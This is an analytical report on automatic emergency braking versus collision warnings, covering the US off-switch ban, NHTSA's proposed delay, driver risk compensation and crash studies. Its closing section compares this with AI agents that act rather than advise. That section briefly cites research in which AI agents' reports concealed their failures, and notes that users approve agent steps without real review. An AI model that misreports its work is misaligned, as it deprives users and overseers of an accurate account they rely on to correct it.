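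FMVSS 127 bans any control that puts AEB in a mode where it does not meet the standard, according to eCFR. The rule allows a secure off switch in police vehicles, and it allows AEB to turn off in low-range four-wheel drive, in tow mode or when another vehicle system would interfere with it. The Ford F-150's setting for keeping AEB off is meant for trucks with equipment such as a snowplow on the bumper, and it does not fit these exceptions well. AEB was off in 14% of the F-150s in the 2023 count, but few of those trucks can have been carrying a plow, because observers checked them between August and October.

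The standard's AEB requirements do not cover driver overrides. In the tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on. A car could therefore pass whether pressing the accelerator cancels its braking or nothing the driver does can cancel it. Makers decide how much control the driver keeps during an emergency, but the ban on off switches prevents drivers from turning AEB off beforehand.

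When NHTSA proposed the ban, several cities and the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety agreed that an off switch would reduce the safety benefit. Many carmakers and suppliers asked for the terms of UN Regulation 152 instead. Some argued that drivers who could not turn the system off would be dissatisfied, and the car dealers' association pointed to a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, argued that if the driver is mainly responsible for driving and AEB only assists, the driver should be able to turn it off.

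A complete ban on AEB off switches would probably add little protection at present. Even where AEB could stay off after a restart, 93% of drivers had it on. Correcting for the other 7% raised the estimated reduction in rear-end crashes only from 49% to 53%. Where AEB comes back on at every start, as in Europe, fewer systems should be off, so a ban would add even less.

Carmakers chose how to tune the systems in that comparison. FMVSS 127 requires cars to avoid contact at higher speeds, which could make them brake earlier and brake unnecessarily more often. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* reports that, according to the carmakers' association, cars would brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers under the current standard. The association has an interest in weaker requirements, but if it is right, more drivers would want an off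 switch when the law no longer allows one.

The standard limits false braking only in specified tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in the road. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce. This limit is about half the deceleration in the Ingolstadt simulator. A car that passes these tests can still brake needlessly for a shadow or an overpass.

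On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, with a 60-day comment period after official publication. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), which still described the delay as a proposal on December 1. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

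A court could also change the standard. The carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The case was still pending when NHTSA made its proposal.

None of the changes in NHTSA's announcement would give drivers an off switch, but the data on false braking could strengthen the case for one. If cars that meet the standard turn out to brake needlessly at highway speeds, a European driver could turn automatic braking off for the rest of the trip, while an American driver would have to rely on whatever override the maker provides.

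## How drivers change their driving

A driver who leaves a safety system on can still lose part of its benefit by driving faster, following more closely or looking at a phone for longer. Researchers call such changes behavioral adaptation. The usual definition, from a 1990 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers any behavior that may follow a change to the road, the vehicle or its users and that was "not intended by the initiators of the change". The definition doesn't require harm, but researchers generally use the term for harmful changes, according to *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance* (Reinmüller, 2019), a doctoral thesis on collision warnings that adjust to the driver's attention.

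Earlier car technology probably made some driving habits safer and others riskier. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that drivers may have signalled more often, especially in bad weather, once they could work turn signals from inside the car. It also suggests that power-assisted brakes must have let drivers approach stops faster.

Risk compensation is a form of behavioural adaptation in which drivers take more risk because they feel better protected, for example by approaching a junction faster because the brakes are better. A driver who has become worse at checking mirrors because they rely on a warning light has also adapted, but hasn't decided to accept more risk. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers and found both kinds of change.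 The drivers described losing skills and being less engaged in driving, as well as a shift in how much risk they noticed and tolerated. Interviews like these show that compensation happens, but not how common it is or how many crashes it causes.

### What the theories predict

Gerald Wilde made the strongest claim in 1982 with his theory of risk homeostasis. He proposed that each driver has a target level of risk, much as a thermostat has a target temperature. If a safety system makes driving feel less risky than the target, the driver takes more risk until the perceived risk returns to the target. Crash rates should therefore stay constant unless the target changes.

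The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as a shorter trip. A safer car makes driving fast less dangerous, so people do more of it. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026), a study of crashes in Texas, cites Peltzman's evidence that this change in driving reduced the benefit of seat belts, and a 2006 study that found the same for airbags and antilock brakes.

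Offsetting need not cancel the whole benefit. Suppose that the expected cost of driving one mile at speed v is

Cost = a ÷ v + (1 − E) × b × v²

Here a is the value of an hour of the driver's time, b × v² is the expected cost of crashes without the system, and E is the share of crashes that the system prevents. The speed with the lowest cost is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − E)^(1/3). If E is 16%, that speed rises by 6%, which raises crash risk by 12%, so the driver ends up with about 6% fewer crashes instead of 16%. A driver who knew the system's benefit exactly and cared only about time and crashes would therefore lose roughly two-thirds of it by driving faster, whereas Wilde's driver would lose all of it.

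Reinmüller also describes two theories that give drivers less reason to compensate for a system that acts only in emergencies.

| Theory | What drivers respond to | What it implies for automatic emergency braking (AEB) |
|---|---|---|
| Wilde | A gap between the risk they perceive and their target | They cancel all the protection they perceive |
| Peltzman | The cost of risky driving compared with its rewards | They cancel some of it if the rewards are worth having |
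| Näätänen and Summala (1974) | Risk that rises above a level they can feel | Little changes, because most driving already feels free of risk |
| Fuller (2000) | How hard the driving task is | Little changes, because AEB does not make ordinary driving easier |

### Why braking might invite more risk than a warning

Drivers might be expected to compensate more, by taking more risks, with systems that brake or steer than with systems that only warn. Forward collision warning (FCW) still needs the driver to respond, whereas automatic emergency braking (AEB) does not. An extra second spent reading a message is therefore less dangerous with AEB, so a driver who weighs risk against reward would probably read for longer.

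But the argument works only if drivers notice the protection, want what riskier driving offers and expect the car to rescue them.

Warnings are much easier to notice than automatic braking. At the rates recorded in the American field test and in the MIT study of Tesla owners, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would hear between 120 and 630 collision warnings. The same driver might never feel AEB brake. Reinmüller cites several researchers who expect drivers to adapt more to systems they can perceive. In 2010 one of them, Grembek, compared survey answers about how obvious various systems were with published driving data, and found that the more obvious systems tended to produce more harmful adaptation. If adaptation depends on frequent reminders, drivers should compensate more for FCW than for AEB.

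Drivers can also learn that a system protects them without experiencing it. Reinmüller found that just expecting to use a collision warning that adapts to distraction could make people drive worse. Similarly, a buyer who has seen an advertisement in which a car stops by itself might drive less carefully from the first day because the car has AEB.

What a driver gains from riskier driving depends on which risk the system reduces. AEB mainly reduces the danger of looking away, so the gain is a few more seconds with a phone or a screen. It does not help a car that enters a bend too fast, so it gives a driver no good reason to corner faster. Reinmüller cites two surveys in which some drivers reported taking more risks because electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, made them feel safer.

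Expecting a system to protect them also affects how people drive. In a 2006 study by Yamada and Kuchar, which Reinmüller cites, drivers with a collision warning sped less when the system missed many dangers. This suggests that some of their speeding depended on trust in the system.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is unpleasant, however, even when it prevents a crash, because the car stops hard with traffic behind it. A forward collision warning (FCW) only beeps. A driver who wants to read messages could therefore use FCW several times a week as a signal to look up, but could hardly use AEB that way. Relying on a warning may more easily become a habit, even though AEB makes inattention less dangerous.

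### How drivers respond to warnings

Warnings have often improved driving in experiments. Rudin-Brown and Noy (2002), in *Investigation of Behavioral Adaptation to Lane Departure Warnings*, tested lane departure warning (LDW) in a simulator and on a test track while drivers entered numbers on a device. Reliable warnings improved lane keeping in both settings. Drivers tended to trust the system highly even when the researchers had deliberately made it inaccurate. Drivers were more likely to report growing trust if they believed that outside forces control what happens to them, or if they had little desire for thrills.

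Better lane keeping does not rule out compensation. The warnings sounded when drivers left the lane, so lane keeping was the behavior most likely to improve. Drivers who felt safer might have chosen to spend more time on a distraction, but the researchers assigned the distraction, so the study could not show this. The misplaced trust is more worrying, because a driver who trusts a faulty lane warning may look away and get no alert when the car drifts.

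Drivers also responded well to a collision warning in a simulator study, *Behavioural adaptation and effectiveness of a Forward Collision Warning System*. The improvement depended on how demanding a mental task they were doing at the same time, which suggests that people need some spare attention to use a warning. Their driving did not get worse when the researchers removed the system, so they had apparently not come to depend on it, though they had used it only for a short period.

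Reinmüller's three studies found more harm. They examined forward collision warning systems that give distracted drivers a stronger or earlier alert and attentive drivers a milder one. Such a system can misclassify a distracted driver as attentive and give the mild alert when the driver needs the strong one. Drivers who knew how the system worked adapted to it, and they performed clearly worse when the strong support they expected did not come.

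These failures would be common with the technology Reinmüller reviews, which usually identified distraction correctly less than 90% of the time. A driver who learned to wait for the strong alert would respond slowly to a mild one, although drivers would not learn to expect a stronger alert from an ordinary FCW that always gave the same one. Drivers can come to rely on a warning even though they still do all the braking.

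### Speeding and hard braking in 195,743 cars

The largest study of everyday driving with warnings, *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings* (Yang, Agarwal and Konana, 2025), also found a change for the worse. It used data that a large carmaker collected from its customers' cars. The 195,743 cars were sold in 2018 and 2019, according to *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an account from Agarwal's university, Texas McCombs. Some had collision and lane warnings, some had only a blind-spot light, and others had neither.

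| Compared with cars without the systems | Hard braking per day | Speeding per day |
|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane warnings | 5.65% more | 5.34% more |
| Blind-spot detection | 6.76% less | 9.34% less |

New Atlas' *Your car's 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving* reports that the study defined hard braking as losing more than 6 mph in a second, or about 0.27 g. It defined speeding as driving more than one standard deviation faster than the average on the same stretch of road, whatever the legal limit. Carmakers almost always sold the collision and lane warnings together, so the study cannot show which of them changed people's driving.

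Some of the extra hard braking may be drivers complying with warnings. In the MIT study, drivers' peak deceleration was about 0.4 g around warnings where a crash was possible, so a sensible response to a serious warning would count as hard braking. For a driver who covers 30 miles a day and brakes hard once a day, an increase of 5.65% is one extra hard braking every 18 days. At one collision warning per 100 miles, the driver would hear about five warnings in that time, and one extra hard braking in response to them would explain the whole increase. In that case, the extra braking might have made drivers safer.

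Compliance cannot explain the extra speeding, because none of the warnings is a signal to go faster. Texas McCombs reports that speeding rose by a further 0.32% for each extra month with the warnings. This growth is better evidence that drivers changed than the extra speeding alone, because buyers who choose collision warnings might be faster drivers to begin with, and that difference should be there from the start. Yang and colleagues controlled for vehicle features and driver demographics, but those controls could miss a preference for speed.

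The drivers may have been compensating for automatic emergency braking (AEB) rather than for the warnings. Neither New Atlas nor Texas McCombs mentions AEB, but carmakers were adding it quickly at the time. *Advances in Personal Auto Ratemaking* (Lettofsky, 2019), a presentation for insurers that draws on IIHS figures, reports that ten carmakers fitted AEB to more than half of the vehicles they built between September 2017 and August 2018. Many cars with collision warning in the study could therefore have had AEB. Until someone separates the cars with AEB from those without it, it is unclear whether the results apply to cars that only warn.

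Yang and colleagues explain the results by how urgently drivers must respond to each system. Collision and lane warnings require an instant reaction, which the researchers link to fast, automatic thinking, and drivers who react this way don't reflect on their driving. A blind-spot light lets drivers think and learn. As the researchers expected from this theory, men and women differed in how much their driving changed with each kind of system.

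How much drivers compensate does not seem to depend on how much a system protects them. New Atlas reports that collisions were 19% lower with blind-spot detection and 15% lower with the other two warnings. Yet drivers with blind-spot detection sped less, the opposite of what we would expect if drivers simply took back whatever safety they gained.

The harm from the worse driving was also modest. Yang and colleagues estimate that the extra hard braking reduced the warnings' safety benefit by 1.71% and that the extra speeding reduced it by 1.66%. If these are percentages of all collisions and do not overlap, the warnings would have prevented about 18% of collisions instead of 15% had driving not worsened, so nearly a fifth of the benefit was lost. If they are percentages of the benefit, only about a thirtieth was lost.

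### How drivers respond to emergency interventions

Experiments with automatic braking have found less compensation than the argument predicts. In *Driving With a Partially Autonomous Forward Collision Warning System*, Muhrer, Reinprecht and Vollrath (2012) had 30 people follow another car through a simulated city, some with FCW and automatic braking and some with neither. Drivers with the system had significantly fewer accidents in critical situations because the system reacted sooner than they did. The researchers also recorded where the drivers looked and found that those with the system were no more involved in a secondary task than those without it.

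This is weak evidence against the fear that AEB will make people look away. If the two groups were of equal size, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so the researchers could have missed a small increase in how long many drivers looked away. A single session also gives people little time to learn which risks they can take without consequences. No group had FCW alone, so the study cannot show whether automatic braking leads to more distraction than a warning does.

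Muslim and Itoh (2021) followed drivers for longer, though with a system that steered. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, 42 people drove a simulator once a week for a month and repeatedly overtook slower cars. In each session, every driver tried to change lanes four times when another car was dangerously close. If that car was completely hidden in the blind spot, the system took over the steering. In the other three situations, it sounded an alarm and stiffened the wheel, but the driver could overpower it. The table gives the totals and the results for two of the situations.

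| Week | Help for the driver | All crashes | Hidden car (system steers) | Fast car from behind (stiff wheel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 77 of 168 | 35 of 42 | 21 of 42 |
| 2 | System and a two-page explanation | 26 of 168 | 9 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 3 | System and training with an illustrated manual | 8 of 168 | 1 of 42 | 7 of 42 |
| 4 | System and practical training | 0 of 168 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

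Taking over the steering worked well almost at once, but stiffening the wheel prevented few crashes with fast cars until drivers had some training. This fits the earlier finding that soft protection depends on how drivers interpret it. At first, many drivers seem to have fought the system. In dangerous lane changes, they turned the wheel by up to about 10 degrees on average in the second week, compared with 6 degrees without the system. In the last two weeks, they turned it by only 2 or 3 degrees.

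The drivers' behavior improved, but the experiment gave them hardly any chance to compensate. The simulator held their speed at 80 km/h until they braked, and the researchers told them when to overtake and to keep both hands on the wheel. The drivers also couldn't see or feel the crashes, which the researchers defined as a time to collision below one second. Practice with the same hazards may have contributed as much to the improvement as the training did. Better understanding did not always bring more trust. Trust and acceptance rose in the third week and fell in the fourth, when nobody crashed, although the fall was just short of statistical significance.

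*Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2021) provides clearer evidence that people count on automatic emergency braking (AEB), even when only another vehicle has it. Participants drove a simulated car without any assistance through intersections while another vehicle approached. The researchers varied whether the drivers believed that the other vehicle had AEB. This belief made them brake later but did not make them less likely to brake. In a second experiment with novice drivers, only those who trusted AEB more showed the delay.

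These drivers had never felt the other car brake. They delayed because they expected it to stop, so this expectation can change how someone drives even without any reminder from the system. But they still braked about as often as before, which suggests that they treated AEB as an extra safety margin rather than a replacement for their own braking.

Delays like this also create a risk for people outside the equipped car. Drivers who expect every new car to stop for them may take less care around one whose AEB is off or fails to detect them. A study comparing equipped and unequipped cars could underestimate this effect, because the careless driver may be in either kind of car.

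### Hours of assistance instead of seconds

Drivers compensate more clearly for systems that help them continuously. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) observed 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds continuous lane centering. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be handling something unrelated to driving, or to have both hands off the wheel, when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

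In two of the three groups, this behavior increased from the first half of the trial to the second, which is consistent with people gradually learning what a system lets them do. The third group was often distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist from the start. Reagan and colleagues suggest that this group came to rely on the system sooner because they often drove in conditions where it performs well.

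Continuous assistance meets all the conditions that AEB meets only partly. Drivers feel it working all the time, and it frees some of their attention for as long as it stays on. They also see it handle ordinary traffic without frightening them. This contrast fits Fuller's theory well, because lane centering makes driving continuously easier, while AEB changes nothing until an emergency. Lane departure prevention (LDP) is closer to AEB, since a driver who used it to stay in the lane would keep drifting to the line and feeling a push.

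The comparison with manual driving probably exaggerates the effect of Pilot Assist, because drivers choose when to switch it on and may choose easy roads, where they would have looked away more anyway. Road choice is less of a problem when comparing the first and second halves, unless the drivers also began to use the system on easier roads. These findings provide little evidence about emergency systems.

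### How much compensation would cancel the benefit

Compensation matters only in relation to the crashes that a system prevents. Let s be the share of all crashes that a system targets and e the reduction in those crashes. The system then lowers the total to 1 − se of what it was. If drivers respond by taking more risk, so that every kind of crash becomes more frequent by a proportion k, the benefit disappears when

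(1 − se) × (1 + k) = 1

which gives

k = se ÷ (1 − se)

Rear-end collisions made up 32% of American crashes in 2013, according to figures that Reinmüller cites. The table uses this share and PARTS's estimates of effectiveness. For lane systems, it uses an invented figure of 10% for the share of crashes that are relevant.

| System | s | e | Reduction in all crashes | Rise in risk that cancels it |
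|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCW and AEB | 32% | 49% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| FCW alone | 32% | 16% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| LDW and LDP | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| LDW alone | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If crash risk grows with the square of speed, drivers would have to go about 9% faster to cancel the benefit of FCW with AEB, but less than 3% faster to cancel that of FCW alone. For LDW, an increase of 0.1% would be enough, which is 0.1 km/h at 100 km/h. No experiment could detect such a small change, so drivers could cancel the benefit of a weak system without researchers noticing. A strong system could still reduce crashes even if drivers sped up noticeably.

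Drivers could take more risks with a system that brakes than with one that only warns, and still be much safer with it. Even if drivers did not compensate for FCW at all, adding AEB would reduce crashes overall unless it made them take at least 12.5% more risk (0.949 ÷ 0.843 − 1).

If the extra hard braking and speeding seen in the data from 195,743 cars together raised all crashes by 3.4%, they would cancel about three-fifths of the benefit of FCW alone, but less than a fifth of the benefit of FCW with AEB.

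The calculation needs one correction when e comes from real crashes. PARTS's estimates already reflect any rear-end crashes that extra risk-taking caused, so only a rise in other kinds of crash could cancel the benefit, and the formula becomes

k = se ÷ (1 − s)

The other crashes would have to rise by 23% to cancel the benefit of FCW with AEB, and by 7.5% to cancel the benefit of FCW alone. PARTS's method cannot rule out such a rise. If a driver texted because they trusted the car to brake in traffic, and then ran off the road, the crash would be in neither the target group nor the control group.

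Both formulas give all crashes equal weight, regardless of severity. If drivers compensate by going faster, their remaining crashes will also be more severe, so a smaller rise in crashes would cancel the benefit. But AEB often reduces the severity of crashes it doesn't prevent, which the formulas also leave out.

### Crashes of every kind in Texas

A study of all crashes can capture effects that are missed by counting only rear-end crashes. Maheshri and colleagues combined records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police accident reports. They sorted the vehicles into 6,268 types by model year, make, model and trim (the model's equipment level). Makers introduced driver assistance on different trims in different years. The top trim of the Acura MDX got it in model year 2015 and the middle trim in 2018, while the lowest trim did not get it in those years. The researchers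 could therefore check whether a trim's accidents fell when it got the systems, compared with other trims of the same model.

When the systems became available, single-vehicle accidents fell by 14% and multi-vehicle accidents by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimated change in fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero but very uncertain, ranging from a 22% reduction to a 28% increase.

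These estimates include the effects of any change in how people drove. If drivers with the new systems texted more and had more crashes of other kinds, the totals include those crashes. Maheshri and colleagues did not measure that response separately, so drivers may have compensated a little, a lot or not at all. The estimates do show that any compensation was not enough to cancel the benefit.

People may also drive more in a safer car, making trips in rain or darkness that they would once have avoided. The Texas cars with the systems covered an estimated 4% more miles, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, accidents fell slightly more per mile than per car, with per-mile drops of about 17% for single-vehicle accidents and 14% for the others.

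Maheshri and colleagues also found that the systems reduced accidents by similar amounts at different speeds, on different roads and in different weather. They interpret this as evidence that drivers' attitudes to risk did not lead them to change their behavior systematically. But the reductions would also be similar if drivers became slightly less careful everywhere, because the benefit would shrink in all conditions. The effect also grew in the model years after a system's introduction. This is weak evidence about whether drivers compensate more as they get used to a car, because later model years have different owners and possibly better systems.

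The size of the reductions is harder to reconcile with other evidence. AEB helps prevent a rear-end crash only if the car behind has it. If every crash involved two vehicles, an equipped car would be the one behind in about 16% of its crashes, and a 49% reduction in those would lower its total by about 8%. The 11% fall in accidents involving more than one vehicle is plausible if blind-spot systems also prevented some. The 14% fall in single-vehicle accidents is more surprising, since PARTS found that lane systems reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes by only 2% to 5%.

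AEB that detects pedestrians might account for part of the difference, if Texas counts pedestrian accidents as single-vehicle accidents. More careful drivers may also have switched to the newly equipped trims. Maheshri and colleagues checked for this and found only small differences in most owner characteristics, and drivers who bought equipped cars at different times had similar crash rates beforehand. Makers may also have improved other equipment on the same trims in the same year. If either explanation is partly right, the true benefit is smaller than 14%, and drivers may have offset more of it than the estimate suggests.

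The Texas results cannot show whether people compensate more for braking than for warnings, because the researchers treated automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and blind-spot systems as one package. Their method could answer the question if enough trims had gained a warning first and automatic braking in a later year. If total accidents fell by less than the drop in rear-end crashes would predict, and only once automatic braking was added, that would be good evidence that drivers take more risks when the car can intervene.

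## What the comparison can show about AI that advises and AI that acts

AI assistants divide in much the same way as driver-assistance systems. Some recommend a flight or point out a mistake in a contract and leave the rest to the user. Others, which developers call AI agents, book the flight or send the contract themselves. Ordinary drivers have lived with both warnings and automatic braking for more than a decade, so their experience could serve as a precedent. The argument would run as follows:

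1. Drivers treat systems that warn differently from systems that brake or steer.
2. They do so because one kind advises and the other acts.
3. AI agents share the features of braking and steering systems that produce the difference.
4. People will therefore treat advising AI and acting AI differently, in the same ways.

### Whether drivers treat the two kinds differently

Warnings and interventions differ a lot in how many crashes they prevent, but much less in what drivers think of them. Adding automatic emergency braking to forward collision warning (FCW) prevents many more rear-end crashes. But the students in the Tsukuba simulator rated automatic braking and a warning about equally, and very few drivers who could turn off the braking and keep the collision warning had done so. In the IIHS trial, drivers trusted active lane keeping less than FCW, but they did not trust adaptive cruise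 control less than FCW, even though it also acts. These results don't show that drivers trust a system less merely because it acts.

### Which differences come from acting

Many of the differences have other possible explanations, such as how often a system alerts the driver, whether it beeps or vibrates, its factory settings and the other features in the same package.

| Finding | Rival explanation | Does acting still explain it? |
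|---|---|---|
| FCW with AEB prevents about three times as many rear-end crashes as FCW alone | Newer cars with better sensors | Yes, because the gap remains in the older cars with AEB |
| Needless braking leads to recalls | Regulators also protect the driver behind | Yes, but this is evidence about regulators |
| Students accepted a steering block less readily than a warning | The block surprised them and stopped a movement they had chosen | Only in part, because they accepted automatic braking |
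| Drivers switch off lane warnings more than collision warnings | Lane warnings are probably more frequent | No, because both systems only warn |
| Drivers leave lane steering on more than lane warnings alone | Sound, menus, factory settings and a sample of ten Hyundais | Not shown |
| Drivers with collision and lane warnings sped more | Many of the cars may also have had AEB | Not shown |

Two findings carry over best from driving to AI: an intervention works even if the person is not paying attention, and its mistakes take effect unless someone stops them in time. Both are true almost by definition of any machine that acts, so establishing them for AI doesn't require driving data. Driving data do measure the size of the effect, but that depends on how quickly a distracted driver looks up, which has no obvious counterpart for someone reading a chat window.

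The claims most useful to AI designers would be about people's trust in a system, their tolerance of its errors and their decisions to switch it off. The evidence that these responses depend on whether the system acts or only advises is weak.

### How far an AI agent resembles emergency braking

| | Automatic emergency braking | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often it acts | Perhaps never in years of driving | At every step of a task |
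| How long it acts | A second or two | Minutes or hours |
| Goal | Avoid a crash, as the driver also wants | Whatever the user has put into words |
| Possible actions | Braking | Anything its software tools allow |
| When the user notices the effect | At once | Sometimes late or never |
| What the user is doing | Driving | Often something else |

AEB can make two basic mistakes, braking when there is no danger and failing to brake when there is. An agent can also misread a vague request such as "clean up my inbox" and do the wrong task competently, or do more than the user meant to allow. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using an agent that can send emails and run commands, asks whether people are bothered more by errors in the output or by steps they had not authorized. In a car, the nearest equivalent to an unauthorized step is braking that comes earlier than the driver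 expects, as in the recalled Hyundais.

Drivers notice when a car brakes needlessly, but a user may never find out that an agent deleted the wrong file, and may have only the agent's own report to go by. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which such reports concealed failures. A user could therefore keep trusting an agent through a series of mistakes that would quickly have ruined a driver's trust in AEB.

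A driver has about a second to override emergency braking, while the user of an agent has time, in principle, to check each step. Many agents ask for approval before they continue, which makes them part adviser and part actor. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review, and that users who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving.

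The arithmetic for an AI agent's approval requests is similar to that for lane warnings. If approving one request in 500 would cause harm and a user gets 50 requests a day, a harmful one comes up about every ten days. An unanswered request stops the agent, whereas a car keeps drifting if the driver ignores a lane warning. But the agent does no work while it waits, so the user has a reason other than trust to click "approve".

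Workload also changes in opposite directions for drivers and AI users when the system acts. Drivers have to respond to a collision warning but not to AEB. Mitchell and colleagues point out that judging a search result takes much less effort than keeping track of a plan with many steps while an AI agent carries it out, so a user who takes supervision seriously may have more to do when the AI acts.

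An AI agent that works for an hour has more in common with continuous driving automation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that the two systems affect drivers markedly differently, because highly automated driving lets them turn to other tasks while adaptive cruise control still requires them to watch the road. Even this precedent is unsettled, since Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed for mental workload and how often drivers look away.

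### Borrowed levels of automation

Researchers who apply ideas from driving automation to AI usually borrow SAE International's scale of levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt it to agents. Their scale starts with a system that can do a single automated task and, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), ends with one that performs all tasks without oversight. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) also uses levels from 0 to 5, and an agent at its Level 3 can decide when to hand control back to a person. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the driving levels are of practical interest because they show how such a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice.

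The SAE levels do not count brief interventions such as automatic emergency braking (AEB) as automation, so these frameworks draw on a different part of the driving precedent, the part about lane centering and self-driving. The frameworks also classify systems without predicting how people will respond to them.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is more useful for comparing advice with action. It defines five levels by the user's role. TrustX, which adopts these levels, describes them as ranging from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. The framework treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. It also takes one agent with one request through all five levels, which is a cleaner comparison than carmakers have ever offered.

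A single scale may still be too simple. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) concludes that people judge separately how much of the work AI should do, how closely humans should stay involved and who should have the authority to decide. Automatic emergency braking does very little of the driving but has nearly all the authority for a second, whereas an agent that drafts 40 letters for its user to sign does most of the work without any authority.

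### A suspect payment, flagged or blocked

Suppose that a bank's AI assistant checks 10,000 payments. Ten are fraudulent and would cost the customer £1,000 each. The assistant picks out nine of them, along with 50 legitimate payments. It could do one of three things with these 59 payments:

- flag them, so that each payment goes ahead unless the customer cancels it;
- block them, so that the customer has to call the bank to get a payment through;
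- hold them until the customer confirms.

Suppose also that half of the customers facing a real fraud act on a flag, and that 80% decline to confirm a held payment. Each needless flag causes the customer irritation valued at £1, and each needless hold £5. The table shows the money saved minus the cost of the needless interruptions. All these figures are invented.

| What the assistant does | If a needless block costs £20 | If a needless block costs £100 |
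|---|---|---|
| Flags | £4,450 | £4,450 |
| Blocks | £8,000 | £4,000 |
| Holds and asks | £6,950 | £6,950 |

Blocking is better than flagging as long as a needless block costs less than £91. The same trade-off determines when a car should brake instead of warn, and it carries over easily to AI.

The other lessons from driving carry over less well. AEB has no equivalent of the hold on a payment, because a car approaching a queue cannot wait for the driver to answer. Drivers often fail to heed a warning because they look up too late, and a louder alert would help them. A customer has several minutes, and is more likely to ignore a flag because a fraudster has convinced them that the payment is genuine, so a louder alert might do nothing for them.

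A block also stops something the customer has decided to do, so its closest precedent is the unpopular steering block in the Tsukuba simulator, not the automatic braking. The AI counterpart of AEB would be an assistant that pays an overdue bill the customer has forgotten. Both assistants act, but the driving evidence gives some reason to expect that customers would resist the one that blocks more.

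When a bank's system blocks a real fraud, a customer who still believes the fraudster will count the block as a mistake, which could hurt the system's reputation. Drivers can make the opposite error and take needless braking for a rescue, which could improve the braking system's reputation.

### From informing to acting in other kinds of work

Broader evidence comes from laboratory tasks such as process control and aviation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis, which Onnasch led. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers expected more automation to improve performance while it worked and worsen performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

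Within each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and then ranked the results, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
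| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 (not significant) |

Six of the experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose the action. The trade-off was sharper in this comparison, with a tau of +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down. These figures support a boundary between informing and acting less strongly than they seem to, because tau measures how consistently results go in one direction, not how large the effect is. The −0.90 also appears to be based on just two experiments, since the other four have no result for breakdowns.

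These findings fit AI agents better than they fit AEB. The experiments tested people who had to resume a task the machine had been doing. A driver whose AEB fails has been driving all along, but someone whose agent stops halfway through reorganizing the company accounts has to take over, as the participants did, and work out what the agent has already changed.

Most participants were students, and critics doubt that the results apply to skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear power simulator. They found no support for it and concluded that it has little to offer designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experimental data cannot be expected to predict how people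 will perform with complex ones.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study did not test their claim, because what failed was a valve in the plant, while the computerized procedures that supported the operators kept working. They add that the study did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings did show the expected trend. But they concede that their meta-analysis included few real operators, and they say it is still an open question whether it applies to complex work.

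The dispute matters for AI agents because they can be involved in both kinds of failure. If a server crashes while an agent is maintaining it, a more capable agent may well help. If the agent itself deletes the wrong database, the lumberjack effect predicts that the more work a person has left to it, the less able they will be to repair the damage.

### Experiments on AI that recommends or acts

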